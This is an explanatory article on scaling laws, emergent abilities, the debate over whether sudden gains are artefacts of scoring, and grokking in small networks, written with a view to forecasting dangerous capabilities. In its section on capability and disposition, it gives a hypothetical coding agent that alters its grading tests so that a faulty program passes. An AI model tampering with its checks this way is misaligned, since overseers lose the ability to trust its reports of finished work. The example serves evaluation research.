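# Do small changes in training produce small changes in AI behaviour? Sudden gains, smooth loss curves and forecasts of dangerous capabilities

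## What it means for behaviour to change smoothly with training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted by training. The average error of its predictions falls along a smooth curve over the course of training, and also from smaller models to larger ones, and researchers can forecast this curve fairly well. The behaviour people care about more, such as whether the model can write a working program or whether it misleads its users, does not always change as smoothly, so whether small changes in training produce small changes in behaviour is an empirical question. This matters for AI safety because a test of one model is often the best evidence about its successor.

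### Training and the scaling law

The training loss is the average penalty for a model's predictions on training text. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training repeats a small update many thousands of times. In each update, the computer measures the loss on a batch of text, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can test each one as a separate model.

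Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers instead of fixed text. Each answer receives a score, called a reward, which may come from people, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

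The smooth curve belongs to the stage before these, the long initial training on text. A scaling law describes it:

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(-b)

Here C is the computing power spent on training, L0 is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of real training runs. With the invented values L0 = 1.5, a = 1 and b = 0.1, and with C counted in multiples of some starting budget, the loss at the starting budget is 2.5. It falls to 2.29 at ten times that budget, 2.13 at a hundred times and 2.00 at a thousand times. Over that thousandfold increase, the probability the model gives to the right token (as a geometric mean) rises from about 8 per cent to about 14 per cent.

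The invented exponent is close to a measured one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used a version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.054, so ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 12 per cent. Later researchers added the floor because it fitted better and, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, interpreted it as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that remains however good the predictor is. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still finds approximate power laws for standard language models. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), however, calls the power law a local empirical model, whose slope can differ from one experimental regime to another. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024),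 a curve with a floor extrapolated well from small runs to a larger one when the experimenters had tuned the optimiser carefully, but poorly in their other set-ups.

The loss curve is also an average over a vast number of tokens, so it can hide sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens. Researchers may average over repeated runs as well. For example, *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) estimated the expected loss from five runs before fitting its law. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a study that followed a million individual tokens through five training runs. The loss on single tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, and did so at consistent points across the runs.

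### What one can change by a little

The claim that behaviour changes smoothly means little unless we know what is being varied. The simplest choice is the number of training steps, because successive checkpoints of one run share the same architecture, data and random choices, and differ only in how long they have been trained. When model size or computing power is varied instead, each point on the curve is a separate run. Developers can also change the data, by adding examples or shifting the mixture, and in reinforcement learning they can change the reward.

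The random seed, which fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its data, is unusual on this list because seed 7 is no closer to seed 8 than to seed 900. Comparing runs that differ only in the seed provides a baseline, and an experimenter who changes the data must show a larger difference than this before attributing it to the data. Barez and colleagues describe a way to separate such influences, called the forked run, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint, vary a single factor and compare the resulting models.

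Comparing models by release date does not isolate the effect of any one change in training. A company's new model may differ from last year's in size, data, fine-tuning and reward all at once, so behaviour can jump between the two even if it depends smoothly on each of these. A finished model can also gain abilities while its weights stay the same. The Georgetown policy research centre CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to think step by step. Once discovered, the technique made existing models much better at mathematical tasks without further training.

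### Capability and disposition

"Behaviour" covers both capabilities and dispositions, which need separate tests. A capability is what a model can do when someone asks it to try, and a disposition is what it tends to do when it has several options. For example, a coding agent with access to the tests used to grade its work may have the capability to alter them so that a faulty program passes. Its disposition to do so is how often it alters the tests when it could have fixed the program instead.

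Testers measure a capability by looking for the best performance they can get from a model. CSET points out that such evaluations can generally show that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. Testers measure a disposition by counting how often a behaviour occurs across a range of situations, so the result depends on which situations they include. A model's dispositions can change without its capabilities changing. For example, a short fine-tuning run might teach a model no new abilities but still change which of its existing ones it uses.

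A model's dispositions can shift sharply because of how its internal scores are converted into probabilities. When a model has two options, its probability of taking one of them is 1/(1 + e^(-d)), where d is that option's score minus the other's. A change in d has little effect on the probability when d is far from zero, but a large effect when d is near zero. For example, as d rises from -2 to 2, the probability rises from 12 to 88 per cent.

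### Why strict discontinuity is the wrong test

In mathematics, a function is discontinuous at a point if its value jumps there however small the change in its input. Almost nothing in training is discontinuous in this sense. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run as a chain of updates, s(t+1) = h(s(t), z), where s is the state of the network and its optimiser, and z is a list of continuous settings, such as the learning rate or the weight placed on each training example. If every update is a continuous function, so is any finite chain of them, and the final model's output probabilities are then a continuous function of z. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams had already applied this idea in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015). They computed exact derivatives of a network's final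 performance by working backwards through its entire training, then used them to adjust learning rates step by step and to create a small training set from blank images.

The argument requires smooth activation functions (the simple non-linear functions applied inside a network). The popular ReLU function has a kink at zero, where its slope switches from 0 to 1. Training uses slopes to update the weights, so the updated weights can jump there. The argument also needs amending for reinforcement learning, where the model samples answers as it trains. Even with the random draws held fixed, a minute change can swap one sampled answer for another, so continuity returns only when the results are averaged over the draws. Finally, the question of continuity does not arise for settings that take only whole-number values, such as the number of training steps or layers. Engstrom and colleagues avoid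 this problem for data by replacing the number of copies of each example with a continuous weight.

Knowing that behaviour changes continuously with training tells us very little, because a continuous function can still be very steep. For example, if a model has a single weight w and loss w²/2, gradient descent with learning rate r multiplies w by (1 - r) at each step. Starting from w = 1, a thousand steps shrink the weight to about 0.00004 in size when r = 1.99, but increase it to about 21,000 when r = 2.01. The final weight is a polynomial in r, and therefore continuous, yet a one per cent change in the learning rate is enough to turn success into failure. A true jump at r = 2 appears only in the limit of infinitely many steps. For a real system, we therefore need to know how steeply behaviour changes with training.

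True jumps in behaviour occur at the last step, when software turns the model's probabilities into an answer. If the software always picks the more likely of two answers, raising one answer's probability from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent switches the output from the other answer to that one. If the software instead samples from the probabilities, the same shift changes the answer in two cases out of a thousand.

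### How steep training is in practice

In a single run, a tiny change in training can produce a large change in behaviour. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice with the same random choices, changing only one starting weight between runs, by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. After three passes through the data, the two networks scored 41.3 and 30.9 per cent. At the end of training, they scored 90.12 and 90.0 per cent.

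The final gap is smaller than the ordinary spread between runs, whose standard deviation was about 0.23 percentage points. But pairs of networks from different starting weights disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the test images, and the one-bit change produced roughly as much variability as a new set of starting weights. In a small language model, pairs disagreed 17.3 per cent of the time, again with almost no change in the average score. Summers and Dinneen put the steepness of accuracy, measured as change in output divided by change in input, at 2.6 × 10^8. The figure is so large because the change in input was tiny, and a far larger change has about the same effect. Average accuracy can therefore stay stable while many individual answers change, and the individual answers may be what matters for safety.

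The effect of a disturbance depends on when in training it occurs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied an image network part-way through training, disturbed one copy and trained both onward under identical conditions. At the very start, changing one weight was enough to lead the copies to distinct solutions, in the sense that the loss rises along the straight line between their final weights. Disturbances of the same size had much less effect only 0.5 per cent of the way into training, and after the halfway point only very large disturbances had any effect. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports an early chaotic phase, with disturbances of size 10^-7. Summers and Dinneen found that sensitivity declined more slowly. Randomness introduced after 50 of 500 passes through the data still made the final accuracies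 vary nearly as much as randomness present from the start. But their randomness continued to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, so the two results are compatible.

Fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network, was generally much more stable in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues. But on some language tasks, the checkpoints with the longest initial training were the most easily disturbed.

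Sensitivity also varies with the training settings. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a tiny network over a fine grid of two learning rates and mapped which runs converged and which diverged. The border was fractal, with new detail at every magnification across more than ten orders of magnitude. This held for a smooth activation function as well as for ReLU. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) extends the finding to decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture of language models. The extreme sensitivity is confined to the border. Most settings lie well away from it, but Sohl-Dickstein observes that the best-performing ones are typically close to it.

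There is also good evidence that how sharply a model responds to changes in training depends partly on the recipe developers choose, and is not a fixed property of neural networks. Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives taken through standard training recipes were often infinite and of little use. Modest changes to the recipe, such as widening the network and scaling down its final output, made the trained model depend much more smoothly on the training setup, with a small loss of accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used the same machinery in *MAGIC* to predict almost exactly how a model's outputs change when they alter its training data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the method makes a straight-line approximation around the original dataset, so one derivative can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of examples.

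### Sharp changes and unforeseen changes

A change is sharp if it happens fast relative to the spacing of the observations. If an ability climbs from 10 to 90 per cent while computing power triples, the change will look sudden when the models tested are a factor of ten apart in computing power, but adding five models in between would show a gradual rise. Similarly, Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for a qualitative shift without assuming that anything is strictly discontinuous.

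A change is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it from the evidence available beforehand. Discussions of language models often treat unpredictability and sharpness as the same thing, partly because the best-known definition of an emergent ability combines unpredictability with the size of the improvement, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. But either can occur without the other. The one-weight example above has a sharp threshold, yet anyone can calculate in advance that it lies at r = 2. CSET describes a forecasting competition in which researchers, asked in 2021 to predict language models' scores in 2022, guessed far too low on certain tasks. Steady progress at a faster pace than they expected would have been enough to produce this error, without a sudden jump. Forecasters can also miss a slow change because they never thought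 to measure the ability.

The more sharply behaviour can change with training, the less a test of one model reveals about the next. Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. Suppose that a harmful behaviour turns up in 1 per cent of trials, and that the next model will use four times the computing power, which is two doublings. If the rate can rise by at most two percentage points per doubling, the next model will show the behaviour in at most 5 per cent of trials, and the old test remains informative. If it can rise by forty points per doubling, the next model's rate could be anything up to 81 per cent. The developer cannot infer from continuity alone which bound applies. A developer who cannot establish a bound by experiment can still test at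 shorter intervals, so that less can change between tests.

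## Sudden gains on arithmetic and reasoning tests, and how far the scoring explains them

Much of the evidence that language models gain abilities suddenly comes from test scores, which depend on the marking rule as well as the model. Debate over how much each contributes grew after Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, the score stays near chance level up to some size and then climbs well above it. Wei and colleagues added that nobody could have predicted the climb by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested.

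### The gains reported in 2022

The main examples of sudden gains came from five families of models, all long superseded: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Models in a family share a design and differ mainly in size. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question that the model had to answer without further training.

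One test in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores rose sharply with the model that had 13 billion parameters (weights) and took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. In the LaMDA family, the rise came at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations. On addition and subtraction with four or five digits, only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored above chance.

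The pattern also appeared on tests other than arithmetic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. Because larger models had not improved on the test, GPT-3's developers suspected a problem with the architecture or training objective and proposed a different design. PaLM later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

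The size at which an ability appears can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

They also anticipated the main objection, that steady progress towards the right answer can go unrecorded when an answer earns a point only if it is completely right. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved with scale even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought this explanation incomplete, because multiple-choice tests with short answers showed similar jumps, and because the loss did not predict the scale at which the score would rise.

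### The objection from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this worry into a full alternative explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start from the scaling law, which says that loss per token falls smoothly as the models in a family grow. The probability of the right token, p = e^(-loss), therefore rises smoothly.

However, testers rarely report p. They convert the model's output into points by a rule that can respond very unevenly to p. Exact match awards a point only if every token is right, and multiple-choice marking awards one only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. A score can therefore jump even though the token probabilities change smoothly. Testing conditions can exaggerate the jump, because testers cannot detect a very low success rate with a small set of questions and may have only a few large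 models to test.

For multiple-choice tests, this argument also depends on many questions flipping from wrong to right at about the same model size. A single question flips when the model gives the correct option the highest probability, but a test score averages over many questions. If they flip at different sizes, the score rises gradually instead of suddenly.

The exact-match part can be worked out in full. Suppose that the correct answer has L tokens, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the first two are right is p × p, and the probability that all L are right is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

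| Accuracy per token (p) | Exact-match score (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

For a ten-token answer, raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors in an average answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 removes about two more errors and adds almost 80 points. If p is the accuracy per token and L is the number of tokens, the slope of the score is L·p^(L-1). One extra percentage point of accuracy per token therefore adds about 0.02 points when p is 0.50 and about 9 points when p is 0.99.

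Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation. In a long addition, for example, one wrong carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster in the same answers, the exact-match score is higher than p^L, and the curve is less steep than the table suggests.

They assume that the loss follows a power law in model size, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is then e^(-L·(N/c)^α). If α is -0.5, a value invented for illustration, and the starting model gets half of its tokens right, a model ten times larger gets 80 per cent of its tokens and 11 per cent of its ten-token answers right. The figures rise to 93 and 50 per cent at a hundred times the starting size, and to 98 and 80 per cent at a thousand times.

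The rise is steep but not instantaneous, since with these numbers the model must grow nearly 500-fold for the exact-match score to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. On the usual graph, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the size by a fixed factor, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without making it steeper. In the example, a ten-token answer at a hundred times the starting size has the same 50 per cent success rate as a one-token answer at the starting size. With the longer answer, the small models fall on the long, flat foot of the curve, where their progress is hard to see. Under this law, a nearly vertical rise would need either a much larger exponent or models widely spaced in size. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last step alone was a 26-fold increase.

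### Marking the same answers differently

Schaeffer and colleagues asked these four models to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose suddenly as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly from model to model. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. Because the outputs were the same, the difference in the shape of the curves can only have come from the scoring. But with only four models, neither curve shows what happens between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

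For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. They searched BIG-Bench with a statistic that divides the total rise in a score by its typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so a single large jump gives a high value. At most five of the 39 scoring methods showed possible emergent abilities. In a separate hand-compiled list of claimed cases, more than 92 per cent appeared under either multiple-choice marking or exact match. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests use those two methods, because if most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues answer in part that BIG-Bench often marks the same task in several ways, and that the jumps do not show up under the other methods. They also warn about chance findings, because BIG-Bench's 220 or more tasks, about 40 scoring methods and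 ten model families make nearly 90,000 combinations in which to look for a jump.

The outputs of the LaMDA models were public, so the team could change the marking directly. They took tasks that showed a jump under multiple-choice marking and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the true value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

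In their last set of experiments, they produced sudden gains on purpose. They chose image tasks because they knew of no reports of abrupt gains there. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size when judged by their average error. The improvement looked abrupt when they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved gradually on single images, but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to classify several in a row correctly to earn a point.

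These experiments show that a marking rule alone can create an apparent jump, and the GPT-3 results are strong evidence that it did so in arithmetic. The experiments do not show that every reported jump arose this way. In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some published cases appear to be mirages, and they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger statement to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributing the mirage solely to the choice of metric.

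### Successes too rare to see

If a model's true success rate on a task is 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no success in 100 trials is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. A tester would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. A model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent. In the first row of the table above, a model that already gets half its tokens right succeeds on one ten-token answer in a thousand, so on a test of 100 questions it would usually look no better than a model that has learned nothing.

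Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by generating many more arithmetic questions. Even under exact-match scoring, all four GPT-3 models performed above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, extended the idea by repeating attempts instead of adding questions. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question, enough to detect success rates near one in 100,000. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on writing short programs, working out dates and guessing films from emoji, which is a standard example of an emergent ability. On all three tasks, small models that an ordinary test would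 score at or near zero improved steadily with size, and their success rates closely followed the exponential formula given above. The fit was good enough to forecast the largest model's coding score from the smaller models' scores.

Even the largest model named the right film in only 0.26 per cent of attempts. A test of 100 single attempts would have missed this ability more than three times out of four.

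Some tasks remained hard to predict even with better resolution. Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require following an unusual pattern set by the examples in the prompt. On five, success rates rose smoothly but increasingly faster than the formula predicts, so a forecast fitted to the small models would have been too low for the larger ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models failed every attempt, even with the full allowance of 100,000.

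A common explanation for sudden gains is that hard tasks have many steps. Hu and colleagues prove that this cannot account for the acceleration they found. If the success rate on each step follows the formula, the success rate on the whole task grows no faster than the formula predicts, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the overall rate. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves quickly with size overtakes one that improves slowly. Curves based on this idea fit their data well, but they had only 20 questions per task and describe their test of the idea as superficial.

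### Scores that stay flat under continuous measures

Repeated sampling works only where a guess almost never succeeds. In a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets about 25 per cent of answers right, and the noise around that figure can hide a small model's progress. For such tests, the best evidence that scoring does not fully explain the gains comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved frequent checkpoints, and plotted each checkpoint's test scores against its training loss.

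Checkpoints with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever the size of the model. On eight of the twelve tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese examination C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens of text, and none made clear progress on these four tests.

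To check whether the scoring method caused the sudden gains, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the right option. This measure has no cutoff, yet it too stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Small sample size probably does not explain the MMLU result, because the test's 14,042 questions give a sampling error of only about 0.4 percentage points. The multiple-choice format does not seem to be the cause either, because scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues think the tests differ because some have harder questions.

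Du and colleagues argue that the Brier score's improvement before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, reflects no knowledge of the answers. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only a score below 0.75 counts as progress. By their reading of the LaMDA results, which depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score, only the largest model did better than uniform guessing. They similarly criticise earlier work that found smooth gains in the probability of the correct answer, because the wrong answers were also becoming more probable and the two probabilities diverged only late in training.

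The finding is more relevant to whether anyone could have predicted the gains than to how sudden they were. Once the loss fell below 2.2, scores rose gradually from chance level. A forecaster who had seen only the chance-level scores would still have had no sign that a rise was coming. The 2.2 figure does not apply to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens. Du and colleagues did not apply the continuous measures to the word problems, where exact-match scoring might be hiding low success rates.

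*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous quantities, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. It presents this as evidence against the claim that jumps come from the metric. In some individual training runs, the probability of the correct token itself changes abruptly, so the smoothness that Schaeffer and colleagues assume does not always hold.

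### When every step has to be right

An all-or-nothing score may be the right one to use even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking* on the blog Windows on Theory, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the athlete can jump about a metre. He argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, are like this because every step in a series must succeed.

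Suppose a model must carry out 50 commands in a row to set up a piece of software, and a single mistake ruins the result. If its success rate per command rises from 95 to 99 per cent, its success rate for the whole job rises from about 8 to about 60 per cent. A tester who gave partial credit would see a modest improvement, but for someone who needs working software, a tool that usually failed now works more often than not. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who needs 50 steps to break into a computer network.

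Schaeffer and colleagues therefore show that a jump in an exact-match score is not, on its own, evidence of a jump inside the model, but the gain in usefulness is still real. Hu and colleagues similarly object that a smooth substitute measure does not explain the rise in the score people care about.

The scoring explanation also leaves much of the forecasting problem unsolved. If testers know the steps of a task and can measure success on each, they can extrapolate those rates and calculate the success rate for the whole task. Barak points out that we do not know how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts, particularly before anyone has solved them. A program can also be written correctly in many ways, so the probability of one reference answer is a poor guide to the chance of success. In its slides *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), ReFORM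 Reading Group questions whether many of the capabilities we care about are smooth functions of token probabilities. Wei's reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), puts the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models first among the reasons why emergent abilities matter.

According to Barak, even someone who could forecast the next model's loss exactly might not be able to predict which new tasks it will solve with ten times the computing power. Schaeffer and colleagues advise forecasting with continuous measures where possible, and collecting far more test data where only an all-or-nothing score will do. For a dangerous task in which every step must succeed, this means measuring the individual steps as well as the final outcome, because models can keep failing the whole task while improving steadily at every step.

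## Grokking: a small network that memorises first and generalises much later

A model sometimes makes progress that does not show in its answers, no matter how finely testers score them. The best-understood example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, after more training on the same examples, starts to get unseen ones right. Researchers have studied grokking mostly in very small networks, where they can work out what the network computes and watch that computation develop during training.

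### The delay

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13. Their main example was division, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. One divided by two is 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which wraps round to 1. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about it only from the equations that contained it. They trained the network on half of all the equations and tested it on the other half.

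The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The test loss worsened from about step 100 to step 100,000. Anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have had good reason to think that the network had only memorised its examples and would never generalise.

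Graphs of grokking usually show training steps on a logarithmic scale, which makes the rise look sudden. In this run, the rise took several times as many steps as the delay before it, and the delay is more surprising than the rise.

A small cut in training data can greatly lengthen the delay. On another task, combining two rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of equations in the training set. When that share was around 25 to 30 per cent, removing one percentage point raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make that time five to eight times as long. If the developer has a fixed number of training steps, a modest cut in data can therefore determine whether the finished network has the ability. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

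### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied what happens between memorisation and generalisation. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, then worked out its algorithm from the weights. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs (complete passes through the training set). Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs.

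The algorithm treats addition as rotation. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, the number a is a turn of a marks, and adding b means turning b marks further. Since 113 marks make a full turn, the sum wraps round automatically. For example, 100 is a turn of 318.6 degrees and 50 is a turn of 159.3 degrees. Together they make 477.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, which ends at mark 37. This is the right answer, because 150 - 113 = 37.

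The network represents each turn by its cosine and sine, which give a position on the circle. If w is the angle between two marks, the computation has three steps:

1. The embedding, a table that converts each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network multiplies these together to get the position after both turns:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) - sin(wa)·sin(wb)
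   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b-c)), which it gets from cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

With a single circle, the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours, which score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles and adds up the scores. On these circles, adding 1 means turning by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 on the 14-mark circle, because 8 × 14 = 112 marks is almost a full turn. But if all five circles count equally, that answer's total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

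Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the computation. Performance fell to chance when they deleted the waves that correspond to the five circles (the key frequencies). When they deleted all the other waves from the output scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so what remained of the network's other computations was slightly harmful.

### Progress before the test score moves

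Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities read from a model's internals that change gradually while a mechanism forms. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the rotation circuit, the part of the network that carries out the algorithm, becomes able to solve the task alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are deleted. It rises as the network starts to rely on the circuit instead of memorised answers for examples it already gets right.

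These measures divide the run into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the circuit grew while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The memorised solution was still present and interfered with the circuit's answers on unseen pairs. Test performance jumped only during cleanup, when further training removed the memorised solution.

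This differs from the arithmetic scores that Schaeffer and colleagues explained by the marking rule. Replacing exact-match marking with test loss, a continuous measure, would not have revealed any improvement here. The test loss stayed high throughout circuit formation, and the progress was visible only inside the network.

It is less clear that anyone could have used it as a warning. Both measures depend on the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the finished network, so someone watching the run for the first time would not have known which frequencies to track. They acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work, and the measures apply only to small networks on this kind of task.

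### Two circuits in competition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay causes training to replace a solution that already gets every training example right. Weight decay is a common addition to training that penalises large weights in proportion to the sum of their squares. Even after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent, the network can lower its loss by giving the right answers higher scores, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay discourages. The best compromise is a circuit that produces high scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call an efficient circuit.

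Varma and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a general circuit is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. Memorisation first brings the training loss down. Training can then reduce the total penalty further by strengthening the general circuit and shrinking the memorised one. They built a simple simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised, whose strengths changed during training. The simulation reproduced the delayed fall in test loss. Test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they made both tables equally fast to learn.

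The account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights to produce the same scores as the dataset grows. A general circuit already gets the new examples right and needs no change, so above some critical dataset size it must be more efficient. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that almost all the output came from the rotation circuit. As expected, memorisation needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the rotation circuit did not.

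They then predicted an effect nobody had reported, which they call ungrokking. If a network that has already generalised continues training on a small enough subset of its original data, memorisation becomes the more efficient solution again, and the network should lose its ability on unseen examples. The networks did lose this ability in experiments. As the subsets got smaller, final test accuracy dropped sharply from very high to nearly zero around the critical size. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference, as they had also predicted, because it does not affect which circuit is more efficient.

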